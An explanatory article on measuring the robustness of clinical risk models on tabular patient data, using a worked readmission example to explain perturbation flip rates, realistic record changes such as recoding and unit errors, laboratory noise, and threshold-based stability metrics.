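# Perturbation flip rates and the robustness of clinical prediction models on tabular data

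## What does robustness mean for a model that reads a patient's record?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a medical event, such as death within 30 days or a return to hospital. Much of the input is tabular data, with one row per patient and one column per feature (age, laboratory results, diagnosis codes). Robustness usually means a model's ability to keep giving the same answer, or a correct one, when conditions change. One measure of it is the perturbation flip rate, the share of patients whose yes-or-no decision changes when researchers alter each row slightly and run the model again. Researchers also use "robustness" for several other properties, and a model can have one of these and lack the rest.

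### From a row to a decision

A hypothetical patient, a 67-year-old woman, is about to go home after a week in hospital. A model estimates her risk of an emergency readmission within 30 days from six features. One is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 67 | 0.02 | 1.34 |
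| Sex (0 female, 1 male) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 138 | −0.005 | −0.69 |
| Diabetes code (1 if present) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Admissions in the past year | 2 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Constant | | | −3.75 |
| Sum, z | | | −1.30 |

The weights are fictional too. The model adds up the contributions to get z = −1.30, then converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1 with the function f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where x is the whole row. Her risk score is 0.214.

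The hospital flags every patient whose score reaches an operating threshold, τ, and a nurse phones the flagged patients within two days. Suppose τ is 0.20, so the woman gets a call. Choosing τ is a medical judgement about two kinds of error. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a model for ovarian tumours, where a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that removes a cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold for that model between 5% and 40%. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 0.20 means accepting up to four unnecessary calls for each useful one.

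Small changes to the record can change the decision. If a clerk forgets the diabetes code, z drops to −1.70 and the score to 0.154, and nobody phones. If the laboratory reports her creatinine as 1.2 instead of 1.4, the score is 0.198, which is also below the threshold. Adding a year to her age moves the score only to 0.218, and the decision stays the same.

### Why a good test result leaves this open

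Developers usually judge a model on held-out data, meaning the records of patients they set aside while building it. Three terms come up in almost every such evaluation.

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the event. It was 49% in the ovarian tumour data of Van Calster and colleagues. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) used heart attack data to study deaths within 30 days, which had a prevalence of 7%.

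AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event (Ebrahim, 2026, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*). A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change AUROC, but even if a woman were at extremely high risk of cancer, her predicted risk would then fall below the threshold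 for advanced surgery.

AUROC and calibration can also miss the effects of small changes in the record. Suppose the laboratory switches to a new creatinine test and every result comes out 0.2 mg/dL lower. In the model above, every patient's z falls by 0.10. The order of the patients does not change, so AUROC stays the same, yet everyone who used to score between 0.200 and 0.216 loses the flag, including the woman in the example. AUROC also barely changes if only her row is altered. Among 2,000 test patients of whom 300 return to hospital, AUROC averages over 510,000 pairs. If she is one of the 300, and her fall from 0.214 to 0.198 takes her below 30 patients who stayed at home, AUROC moves by 0.00006. Calibration does change when a shift affects everyone, but it describes groups, and a group's average can stay the same while individual patients cross the threshold in both directions. The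 held-out rows also normally come from the same laboratory and the same coders as the training rows, so the test does not include the altered version of her record.

### The models in use

The example uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. This makes the effect of any change in the row easy to calculate by hand.

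A random forest consists of many decision trees. The algorithm learns each tree from a random sample of the patients, as a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The risk score is the fraction of trees that predict the event, so if 400 out of 500 do, the score is 0.80.

Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but builds them one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common software packages.

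Tabular foundation models are large neural networks pretrained on millions of simulated tables. Such a model takes the records of a hospital's past patients as a prompt and returns a new patient's risk in one pass, without fitting any parameters to the hospital's data.

No model family is clearly best on clinical tables. Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks its tabular foundation model first on seven general benchmarks. On the one benchmark that includes tests on unseen groups (such as a new hospital) and later time periods, tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still did best on those tests. On clinical data, *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* places an earlier TabPFN and CatBoost together in the top tier across eight datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost outscores TabPFN-3 on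 two large collections of intensive care records, MIMIC (0.819 to 0.792) and eICU (0.792 to 0.759), while TabPFN-3 is ahead on the diabetes and heart disease tables. *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, which covers emergency and critical care, finds that XGBoost is often the strongest baseline and that foundation models are approaching its performance. A robustness test for clinical tables therefore has to work on both tree models and neural networks.

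### Four questions under one name

A patient's record can change by accident while the patient stays the same. For example, someone may enter a diagnosis in less detail, or a database query may miss a chronic illness. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing clinical models before hospitals use them, defines the perturbation flip rate as how often such changes to the record alter a fixed model's decision.

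The change may also be deliberate. An adversary who can query the model searches the permitted changes and needs only one that pushes the score across the threshold. In the example, lowering the creatinine by 0.2 does this, but adding a year of age does not. A test that happened to alter only the age would therefore miss the flip that a search would find.

Moving the model to a different population can also make its decisions wrong, even if the woman's row stays the same. At a new hospital she would still score 0.214 and still get her call. But if that hospital readmits half as many patients like her, her real risk is closer to 0.11, and the unchanged decision to call her is no longer justified at τ = 0.20. Ebrahim compared three tabular foundation models with logistic regression and found that, on real data, none of them withstood a change in event rate between populations. Recalibrating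 on 500 local patients largely corrected the problem.

Finally, the developers may refit the model, and the new version gives her a different score even though her row and her hospital are the same. Miller and Blume trained each of several models 100 times and recorded how far each patient's risk moved. In simulated data, with 500 new training patients drawn each time, people whose true risk lay between 0.4 and 0.5 received logistic regression scores spread over 26 percentage points and two-layer neural network scores spread over 49. The two models hardly differed in accuracy. When the training patients stayed fixed and only the random seed changed, the neural network's spread was about 14 points. The seed is the number that starts the random choices in training, so 14 points is still a lot for a choice with no medical content. But it is less than a third of 49, which doesn't fit well with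 the paper's summary that the two sources of variation are comparable. Spread does not always change decisions. In the heart attack data, the threshold was near 0.07, and much of the neural networks' variation occurred among high-risk patients far above it.

Models with the same AUROC can disagree about a patient's risk. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models on 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Three of the models had an AUROC of 0.84. For one patient, one of these three gave a risk of 0.028, above the threshold of 0.02, while the other two gave 0.012 and 0.011, below it. The disagreement is a little less striking because the model that gave 0.028, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, put every patient in the dataset above the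 threshold.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models for ovarian cancer and applied them all to the same 100 patients. When only the training sample varied, an average of 6% of models disagreed with the majority about a patient at a threshold of 0.1, and larger samples reduced this to 1%. When the team also varied the type of model, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the training data, disagreement fell only from 12% with 400 training patients to 11% with 10,000. Mean AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93.

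A flip rate measured on one fitted model may not hold for the next version of that model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 15 versions of a model for acute kidney injury on hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. All 15 performed about equally well on the ordinary test data. The team then shifted the time of day of the entries and removed blood tests outside a basic panel to imitate differences in hospital routine. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed flipped different numbers of decisions, mostly for different patients and at different times. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that the alterations were not purely clerical, because kidney function varies over the day and the missing tests carry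 medical information.

### What researchers have studied so far

The broadest survey of the field is a scoping review, which maps a literature without pooling its results. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, searched three databases in March 2023, added records from other sources, read 729 in full and kept 274. Because one study may test several models or kinds of data, they counted combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness concept, and found 526. They sorted these into eight concepts, which they arranged by stage in a model's life. The table's right-hand column instead matches each concept to the questions above.

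| Concept | What varies | Closest question |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Unintended changes during measurement or processing, such as random noise in a laboratory value | Accidental change |
| Missing data | Some of the inputs are absent | Accidental change |
| Label noise | Errors in the outcomes used for training | Refitted model |
| Imbalanced data | One outcome is rare in the training data | Refitted model |
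| Feature extraction and selection | Which features the developers keep, and how reliably software derives them from images | Refitted model, partly accidental change |
| Model specification and learning | Type of model, settings and training strategy | Refitted model |
| External data and domain shift | Population, care setting or equipment | Different population |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs altered on purpose to change the prediction | Deliberate change |

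Input perturbations were the most studied concept, with 142 of the 526 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data the least, with 15 (3%). Adversarial attacks appeared only in work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and about 90% of that work used images. Balendran and colleagues explain this by noting that these attacks change an image in ways a human can barely see. A row of laboratory values has no obvious equivalent. They also excluded papers that only proposed a new way of constructing attacks, which lowered the count for adversarial attacks.

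The search may have missed work on refitted models, which is often called "stability", because its main terms were "robust", "noise" and "perturbation". Images accounted for 167 combinations. Clinical data accounted for only 82 and were a minority even of the tabular data, which consisted mostly of molecular measurements such as gene expression (105) and features derived from images (84).

Bellibatlu and colleagues cite the review for the claim that stability under input perturbation is "among the least tested" notions of robustness, but by the review's count it is the most tested. Their claim may still be right for changes to clinical records. The 142 combinations in that count include blurred and rotated images and outliers in gene expression data. Only 82 combinations across all eight concepts used clinical data, and about a fifth of those dealt with missing values, so at most about 66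 could have tested any other change to a clinical record.

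## What counts as a small change to a clinical record?

*TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), describes robustness testing as a check on how a model responds to "small, plausible perturbations" of its inputs. The meaning of that phrase is fairly clear for images. Every pixel is a brightness on the same scale, often from 0 to 255. A tester can add a random number between −2 and 2 to each pixel, and anyone can look at the result and confirm that it still shows the same chest X-ray.

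Adding the same amount to every value doesn't work for the 67-year-old woman in the example. Adding 2 to her systolic blood pressure of 138 mmHg changes almost nothing, but adding 2 to her creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL would indicate severe kidney disease. Her diabetes code can only be 0 or 1, and her number of admissions must be a whole number. Her age follows from her date of birth, so it doesn't fluctuate, though a clerk can record it wrongly.

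Many tables also contain columns that software computes from other columns. Body mass index (BMI) is weight divided by the square of height. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which describes how much blood the kidneys filter per minute, comes from creatinine, age and sex. Thöni, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Biological variation and reference change value of the estimated glomerular filtration rate*, give an older version of a common equation. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 mg/dL, it is

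eGFR = 144 × (creatinine/0.7)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age

The woman's eGFR is therefore 39, and it would be 47 if her creatinine were 1.2. Noise that lowers her creatinine to 1.2 but leaves her eGFR at 39 creates a row that no 67-year-old woman could have.

### Six ways to change a record

Bellibatlu and colleagues require that a perturbation preserve the patient's clinical state. The table shows six families of changes that can meet this requirement, with one example of each from the woman's record. Her original score is 0.214 and the threshold is 0.20. In the formulas, v is a single value in her row.

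| Family | Rule | Change to the woman's record | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding | Code c becomes m(c), where m is a mapping table | Her diabetes code changes from 250.00 to E11.9, and software that knows only the old codes sets the diabetes column to 0 | 0.154 |
| Unit conversion | v becomes k·v | Her creatinine changes from 1.4 mg/dL to 123.8 µmol/L, and nobody converts it back | 1.000 |
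| Rounding | v becomes q·round(v/q) | Her creatinine goes from 1.4 to 1, the nearest whole number (q = 1) | 0.182 |
| Measurement noise | v becomes v·(1 + ε), where ε is random | Her creatinine comes out 3% lower, at 1.36 | 0.211 |
| Missing value | v becomes g, a value that the software fills in | Her creatinine result gets lost, and the software fills in a normal value of 0.8 | 0.168 |
| Shifted timing | The software computes the row at time t + δ instead of t | The software counts back a year from her discharge instead of her admission a week earlier, so an old admission drops out and the count falls from 2 to 1 | 0.161 |

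The recoding example involves the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). American hospitals switched from its ninth revision to its tenth in late 2015, and the US government published files that map the codes in each direction. The woman loses her diabetes flag only because the software looks for the old codes. If someone adds the new codes to its list, her diabetes column stays at 1 and her score does not change.

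Diabetes without complications is easy to translate from ICD-9 to ICD-10, but other diagnoses can be harder. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* describes five kinds of mapping. An old code may have one equivalent, split into several new codes, merge with other old codes, have no counterpart, or belong to a "convoluted" group of codes that map to each other in both directions. When a code splits, the tester has to choose one of the new codes, which can affect the result. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* cites an analysis of 24,008 billing diagnoses from Illinois in which 36% of the code mappings were convoluted.

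The same review shows why a mapping table cannot fully reproduce a new coding system. When the United States made the switch, changes in the recorded frequency of some diseases among Medicare inpatients ranged from −8.9% for irregular heart rhythms to +10.9% for psychoses. The patients themselves are unlikely to have changed that much in one quarter. Some of the difference probably came from coders using the new codes differently, which a tester who only translates the old codes will miss.

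A tester can also make diagnosis codes less specific. E11.22 means type 2 diabetes with diabetic kidney disease, and cutting it to E11 leaves only type 2 diabetes. The patient is the same, but the record no longer shows the kidney disease, so a model that uses it may have good reason to give a different score.

Laboratory tests have their own coding system, LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes). *Encoding laboratory testing data* compared the codes that five medical centres used for 331 tests with the codes the manufacturers recommended, and found that 41% did not match. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* reports that creatinine can have many LOINC codes, depending on the unit, the body fluid and the method. If the researchers' list omits the code a hospital uses, that hospital's creatinine results appear to be missing.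 Realistic changes to LOINC codes therefore often delete a value.

A correctly handled unit conversion has no effect. The laboratory multiplies the value by k, the software reads the unit and divides by k, and the model receives the original 1.4. The flip rate is zero for every model, so this test can only find faults in the software around the model.

A missed unit conversion can change a score greatly. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives a factor of 11.312 for converting creatinine from mmol/L to mg/dL, so 1 mg/dL is 88.4 µmol/L. If the model treated the woman's 123.8 µmol/L as 123.8 mg/dL, z would jump from −1.30 to 59.9 and her score would round to 1. Someone would probably notice a ward full of patients with a risk of 100%. An error that makes the value too low is harder to spot. If the laboratory reports her creatinine as 0.124 mmol/L and the model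 treats this as 0.124 mg/dL, she gets a plausible score of 0.126 and loses her phone call.

Unit mix-ups occur in clinical data. In *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, an international study of kidney patients, creatinine arrived in units including µmol/L, mmol/L, mg/dL and g/L. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* reports that missing or inconsistent units affect up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems.

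Range checks catch only some of these errors. *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability* describes cleaning a British COVID-19 dataset by converting creatinine values below 0.5, assuming they were in mmol/L, and discarding values between 0.5 and 20 because they could have been errors or results in mg/dL. That rule would delete the woman's 1.4. For urea, the normal ranges in the two units overlap (2–7 mmol/L and 6–20 mg/dL), and the paper reports that it was not possible to work out which hospitals had used which unit.

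Rounding usually changes the score less. If a nurse rounds the woman's blood pressure from 138 to 140, her score falls only to 0.212. Reporting limits have a similar effect, because a laboratory may give a low result only as "less than" some number. The British team found results for troponin, a marker of heart damage, recorded as "<3", "<5" and "<10", and set all of them to 10.

The effect of a missing value depends on how the software fills the gap. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, used two common methods in their models of death in hospital. For the neural networks, they filled in the patient's latest measurement from the 48-hour record, or a normal value if there was none. For most of the other models, they used the average of the training data. Suppose the woman's creatinine was 1.5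 yesterday, a normal value is 0.8 and the training average is 1.1. Her score would be 0.223 with yesterday's value, 0.168 with the normal value and 0.190 with the average, and she would keep her flag only with yesterday's value. Some databases enter a zero when there is no result. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* used such a database and had to turn the zeros back into missing values. If the model treated a zero as a real measurement, the woman's score would be 0.119.

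Deleting a value preserves the patient's clinical state if the deletion simulates a result that was lost before it reached the database. This is less clear if it simulates a doctor's decision not to order the test, because that decision is evidence of how ill the patient seemed.

Published tests can be cruder than these examples. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend perturbations based on ICD revisions, LOINC codes and unit changes, but in their experiments they only applied random noise and multiplied age by 1.05 or 1.06. They call the random noise a baseline, not a final clinical test. They describe the age change as an approximation of a change in units or granularity, but converting years to months would multiply age by 12. Multiplying the woman's age by 1.05 makes her 70, and being three years older is a real difference between patients, so the change doesn't meet their own requirement.

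### How much noise is realistic?

Laboratory scientists have measured how much test results vary when nothing important has happened to the patient. They express this variation as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Analytical variation, CV_a, is the imprecision of the measurement, and within-person variation, CV_i, is the natural fluctuation around a patient's usual level.

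The reference change value (RCV) combines the two. It is the smallest difference between two results from the same person that this variation is unlikely to explain:

RCV = Z × √2 × √(CV_a² + CV_i²)

Z is 1.96 for a probability of 95%. The formula includes √2 because both results vary. Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring*, calculated RCVs from 22 months of quality control data at 29 Malaysian primary care laboratories, taking the within-person figures from a European database.

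| Test | Analytical variation | Within-person variation | RCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 2.7–3.5% | 4.4% | 14–16% |
| Glucose | 1.7–1.8% | 4.7% | 14% |
| Triglycerides (blood fats) | 1.7–1.8% | 19.8% | 55% |

A tester who applies the same percentage of noise to every column will badly misjudge what counts as a small change for some of them. A 20% change is ordinary for triglycerides but probably clinically meaningful for glucose.

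The within-person figure for creatinine is uncertain. Thöni and colleagues pooled 37 studies and got an average of 5.2%, but individual results ranged from 1.2% to 13.4%. The formula also leaves out differences in how staff collect and handle samples. Studies keep these differences to a minimum, but Thöni and colleagues note that they are a large source of variation in everyday care, so realistic noise may be larger than the values in the table.

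Machine learning researchers often set the noise as a percentage of the column's standard deviation instead. In work for the bank Wells Fargo, Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) call this percentage the budget, and they use 5% for numeric columns in the main example of *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. A drawback of this method is that the size of the noise depends on who is in the dataset, because the standard deviation does.

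In a dataset of mostly healthy adults with an average creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL, the standard deviation would be about 0.14 mg/dL, based on the figures in *Routine serum creatinine measurements* of 6.0% for variation within people and 14.7% for variation between them. Noise at 10% of the standard deviation would be 0.014 mg/dL, which is less than the measurement error of a typical laboratory. In a hospital dataset, a few patients with kidney failure might raise the standard deviation to 1.2 mg/dL, and noise at 10% would then be 0.12 mg/dL.

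The next table applies this to the woman, who loses her flag if her creatinine falls by more than 0.173 mg/dL. It assumes normally distributed noise and uses the lower analytical figure of 2.7%. The rows for repeated tests include the √2 from the RCV formula because her recorded value of 1.4 already contains some error.

| Source of the noise | Standard deviation of the noise (mg/dL) | Chance that she loses her flag |
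|---|---|---|
| 10% of the column's standard deviation, mostly healthy adults | 0.014 | Practically zero |
| The laboratory analyses the same sample again | 0.053 | 0.06% |
| 5% of the column's standard deviation, hospital patients | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| The laboratory analyses a new sample from another day | 0.10 | 4.5% |
| 10% of the column's standard deviation, hospital patients | 0.12 | 7.5% |

So "10% noise" can be far too weak in one dataset and slightly too strong in another. Even within the hospital dataset, it does not suit every patient, because noise of 0.12 mg/dL is 20% of a creatinine value of 0.6 but only 1.5% of a value of 8. Making the noise proportional to each patient's value, based on the published variation, avoids both problems. Prakash and colleagues offer a partial solution by adding less noise where many patients have similar values and more where the data are sparse.

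They also recommend noise that follows the correlations in the data, so that columns that usually rise together are also perturbed together. In their credit card data, this noise moved predictions 12–17% more than independent noise of the same size. For laboratory errors, though, independent noise is often more realistic. Creatinine and urea rise together as kidneys fail, but a random error in the creatinine test does not affect the urea test. Correlated noise makes more sense for natural fluctuations, such as those from mild dehydration, which can raise both.

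### Could the new row belong to a real patient?

A perturbed row should at least contain valid values. Prakash and colleagues reset any value outside the observed range to the minimum or maximum, and round counts to whole numbers. After rounding, a count changes only if the noise is at least 0.5, so with a small budget the woman's two admissions would almost always stay at two. Prakash and colleagues therefore increase the noise for counts. But adding or removing one admission changes her z by 0.35, as much as a change of 0.7 mg/dL in her creatinine, so even the smallest possible change to this column may not count as small.

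The columns also have to agree with each other. The safest way to ensure this is to change the original record and then recompute the row. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) use this approach for credit card fraud in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. One of their columns counts a card's transactions in the past 24 hours. If a tester changed that count from 5 to 12, several other transactions would have to move in time to make it true, which would alter their rows too. Melo and colleagues instead shift the time of the transaction and then update the count, using estimates where an exact calculation would take too long. A hospital can do the same with admission dates. Changing a patient's weight should also change the BMI. In gut microbiome data, the columns are often shares of a total, so raising one share has to lower others.

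A row can pass both of these checks and still be implausible. Li, Huang and Pan (2026), in *Stability and robustness of minimal majority vote interpretable ensembles*, tested simple models on six public datasets after reducing every feature to 0 or 1. They flipped each feature independently, with a probability of 0.2 in their main results. Most of the datasets had eight features, and at that size this changes 83% of the rows and an average of 1.6 features per row. Many of the new rows were combinations that did not occur in the training data. The share of rows inside the observed data fell by 0.06 to 0.51, depending on the dataset.

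Li and colleagues conclude that their results are stress tests under a shift in the data, not tests of small changes to ordinary rows. Only one of their six datasets was medical (the others included irises and banknotes), so the exact figures may not apply to hospital records. But many features in hospital records depend on each other, and flipping them independently could easily produce a record of a patient on dialysis with no kidney disease.

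Prakash and colleagues allow only combinations of categories that occur in the training data. Without expert advice on which categories are close, they compare average outcomes. Two diagnoses therefore count as close if patients with them have similar outcomes on average, even if the diseases have nothing in common. This probably makes models look more stable than they are, because swaps between categories with similar outcomes are least likely to change a prediction.

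Staying inside the training data is also the wrong rule for some clinical tests. When a hospital adopts ICD-10, none of the new codes appear in a model's ICD-9 training data, and the tester wants to imitate that situation. Missed unit conversions also put records outside the training data, because they produce values that no patient could have. In these tests, the patient and the mistake should both be realistic, but the resulting row may look like nothing in the training data.

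### When should the prediction change?

A model that gives every patient a risk of 0.10 never flips, but it is useless. Pias and colleagues show that unresponsiveness is a real danger. With guidance from doctors, they created test cases of seriously ill or deteriorating patients and gave them to models that predict death in hospital. The models failed to recognize 66% of the injuries.

Prakash and colleagues recommend small noise budgets because a good model should change its predictions under a large one, and a model that doesn't may have missed a real pattern in the data. They admit that even with a small budget, it is hard to tell instability from proper sensitivity. Risk may rise steeply at some level of a laboratory value, and a model that has learned this will look unstable for patients near that level. They suggest checking whether a steep rise in predicted risk makes sense before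 treating it as a fault in the model.

For laboratory tests, the RCV roughly separates noise from real change. If the woman's creatinine doubled to 2.8, noise would be a very unlikely explanation, and her score should rise (it would go to 0.354). Changes smaller than the RCV can also be real, and a hospital that wants to be 99% sure needs a wider limit. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* gives a 99% limit of 19% for creatinine.

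You also can't tell the cause of a change from its size. The woman loses her phone call when her creatinine falls from 1.4 to 1.2. This 14.3% fall is right at the lower end of the RCV for creatinine, and it could happen for at least three reasons. The laboratory may have introduced a new test that gives lower results for everyone, a second sample may have come out lower by chance, or her kidneys may have recovered a little. The right response is different in each case, even though the new row is identical.

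If a patient's result changed because the laboratory has a new test, her risk is the same as before and her score should be too. A flip in this case is an error, which the hospital can fix by correcting for the difference between the tests. If the result changed because her kidneys have recovered, her risk has probably fallen and her score should fall too.

Chance variation is the most difficult case. The woman's true risk has not changed, but the model's input does not show that. On average, patients with a recorded creatinine of 1.2 have healthier kidneys than patients with 1.4, so even the best possible model would give the two rows different scores, and some patients near the threshold would flip. That model would have a flip rate of zero only for changes such as recoding and unit conversion, at least when the new record contains the same information as the old one. A flip caused by measurement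 noise may only mean that one blood test is too little evidence to decide who gets a call. Averaging the woman's two results gives a creatinine of 1.3 and a score of 0.206, which is just enough to keep her on the list.

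## How are the Perturbation Flip Rate and the Perturbation Sensitivity Score computed?

To measure how many patients a change like the ones above would affect, Bellibatlu and colleagues compare each patient's decision before and after it.

Let d(x) be 1 if the model flags the row x, meaning f(x) ≥ τ, and 0 if it does not. For n patients, the Perturbation Flip Rate (PFR) of a perturbation φ at threshold τ is

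PFR(φ, τ) = (1/n) × Σ |d(xᵢ) − d(φ(xᵢ))|

Each patient adds 1 to the sum if the decision flips and 0 otherwise. A patient who gains a flag does not cancel out a patient who loses one, so the PFR can be high even when the number of flagged patients stays the same. The formula doesn't use outcomes, so a hospital can compute the PFR before it knows which patients came back, but it doesn't show which of the two decisions was better.

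The Perturbation Sensitivity Score (PSS) is the plain average of the PFRs over a perturbation battery Φ, the chosen set of perturbations:

PSS(Φ, τ) = (1/|Φ|) × Σ PFR(φ, τ)

where |Φ| is the number of perturbations in the battery.

Both measures ignore any change that leaves a patient on the same side of the threshold. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore add Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the patients before and after the perturbation. If rᵢ is the number of places that patient i moves in the ranking, and no two patients have the same score, the correlation is

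ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ rᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses completely.

By default, a model passes if its PSS is below 0.05 and its rank correlation is above 0.95 for every perturbation in the battery. Bellibatlu and colleagues base the 5% on a common tolerance for decision errors in validation studies and describe these limits as starting values that users should adjust.

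### Ten patients and three perturbations

Suppose the 67-year-old woman is patient 5 of ten, and the model and the threshold of 0.20 are the same as before. The hospital tests three perturbations:

- The new creatinine test from earlier lowers every result by 0.2 mg/dL and everyone's z by 0.10.
- A data export rounds every age to the nearest ten years. A patient's z changes by 0.02 for each year added or removed.
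- The switch to ICD-10 makes the software miss diabetes, so the z of every patient with diabetes falls by 0.40.

| Patient | Age | Diabetes | Original score | New creatinine test | Rounded age | Lost diabetes code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | No | 0.401 | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.401 |
| 2 | 64 | Yes | 0.310 | 0.289 | 0.293 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 72 | No | 0.297 | 0.277 | 0.289 | 0.297 |
| 4 | 76 | No | 0.289 | 0.269 | 0.306 | 0.289 |
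| 5 | 67 | Yes | 0.214 | 0.198 (flip) | 0.224 | 0.154 (flip) |
| 6 | 59 | No | 0.208 | 0.192 (flip) | 0.211 | 0.208 |
| 7 | 74 | No | 0.168 | 0.154 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| 8 | 73 | No | 0.160 | 0.147 | 0.152 | 0.160 |
| 9 | 66 | Yes | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 48 | No | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 0.083 |

The model originally flags patients 1 to 6. The next table gives the results.

| | New creatinine test | Rounded age | Lost diabetes code |
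|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| PFR | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Σ rᵢ² | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.927 | 0.891 |
| Mean absolute change in score | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.018 |

The PSS is (0.20 + 0 + 0.10)/3 = 0.10, twice the default limit.

The new creatinine test flips two patients without changing the order. Rounding the ages flips nobody, but patient 4 overtakes patients 2 and 3, and patient 9 overtakes patients 7 and 8, which brings the rank correlation below 0.95. If the nurse had time for only three calls and phoned the patients with the highest scores, patient 4 would get a call instead of patient 3.

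The PSS doesn't show how the flips are spread across patients. Patient 5 accounts for two of the three flips, but the PSS would be the same if three different patients had one flip each. The PSS also depends on which perturbations the tester includes. Correctly handled unit conversions never flip a prediction, so adding four of them to this battery would lower the PSS from 0.10 to 0.04, and the model would meet that limit without any improvement. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the PSS is "a property of the chosen perturbation battery" and advise readers to judge the score and the battery together.

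### Moving the threshold instead

Bellibatlu and colleagues measure the effect of changing the threshold separately, using the Threshold Flip Rate, TFR(τ, τ₀). This is the share of patients whose decision changes when the threshold moves from τ₀ to τ and every row stays the same. In the example, if the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.25, patients 5 and 6 are no longer flagged, so the TFR is 0.20. If it falls from 0.20 to 0.15, patients 7, 8 and 9 are also flagged, so the TFR is 0.30.

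The near-threshold share, W_δ(τ₀), is the share of patients whose score lies within δ of the threshold. With δ = 0.05, five of the ten patients score between 0.15 and 0.25, so the share is 0.50. It equals the sum of the two TFRs above because it counts everyone affected by a move of 0.05 in either direction.

A hospital can calculate both measures from its list of original scores, without changing any records. Raising the threshold can only remove flags and lowering it can only add them, whereas a perturbation can remove one patient's flag and add another's. The new creatinine test is a special case because it lowers everyone's z by the same amount, so it flips exactly the patients who would lose their flags if the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.216.

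A high TFR is also harder to call a fault, because a hospital that raises its threshold when it has fewer nurses wants fewer patients to be flagged. By default, Bellibatlu and colleagues try 17 thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90 and require the largest TFR to be at most 0.10. To pass, a model can place at most 10% of patients between 0.10 and the operating threshold, and at most another 10% between the operating threshold and 0.90. This is a strict requirement when an event is hard to predict, because many patients then really do have intermediate risks. Their limit for the near-threshold share is less demanding and allows up to 15% of patients to score within 0.05 of the threshold.

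### Where the measure comes from

Bellibatlu and colleagues name these sources for the PFR and PSS: a 2021 paper by Finlayson and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Subbaswamy and Saria, the review by Balendran and colleagues, and a 2018 paper on adversarial robustness by Madry and colleagues.

The PFR has the same form as the "fooling ratio" used in image recognition, with one fixed change applied to every input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single faint pattern that would change a network's answer when added to almost any photograph. The fooling ratio is the share of images whose label changes. For one network, VGG-F, it reached 93.7% on images that they had not used to find the pattern. They built the pattern step by step to cause as many flips as possible, while a tester who uses the PFR picks a coding change or a rounding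 rule because hospitals encounter it.

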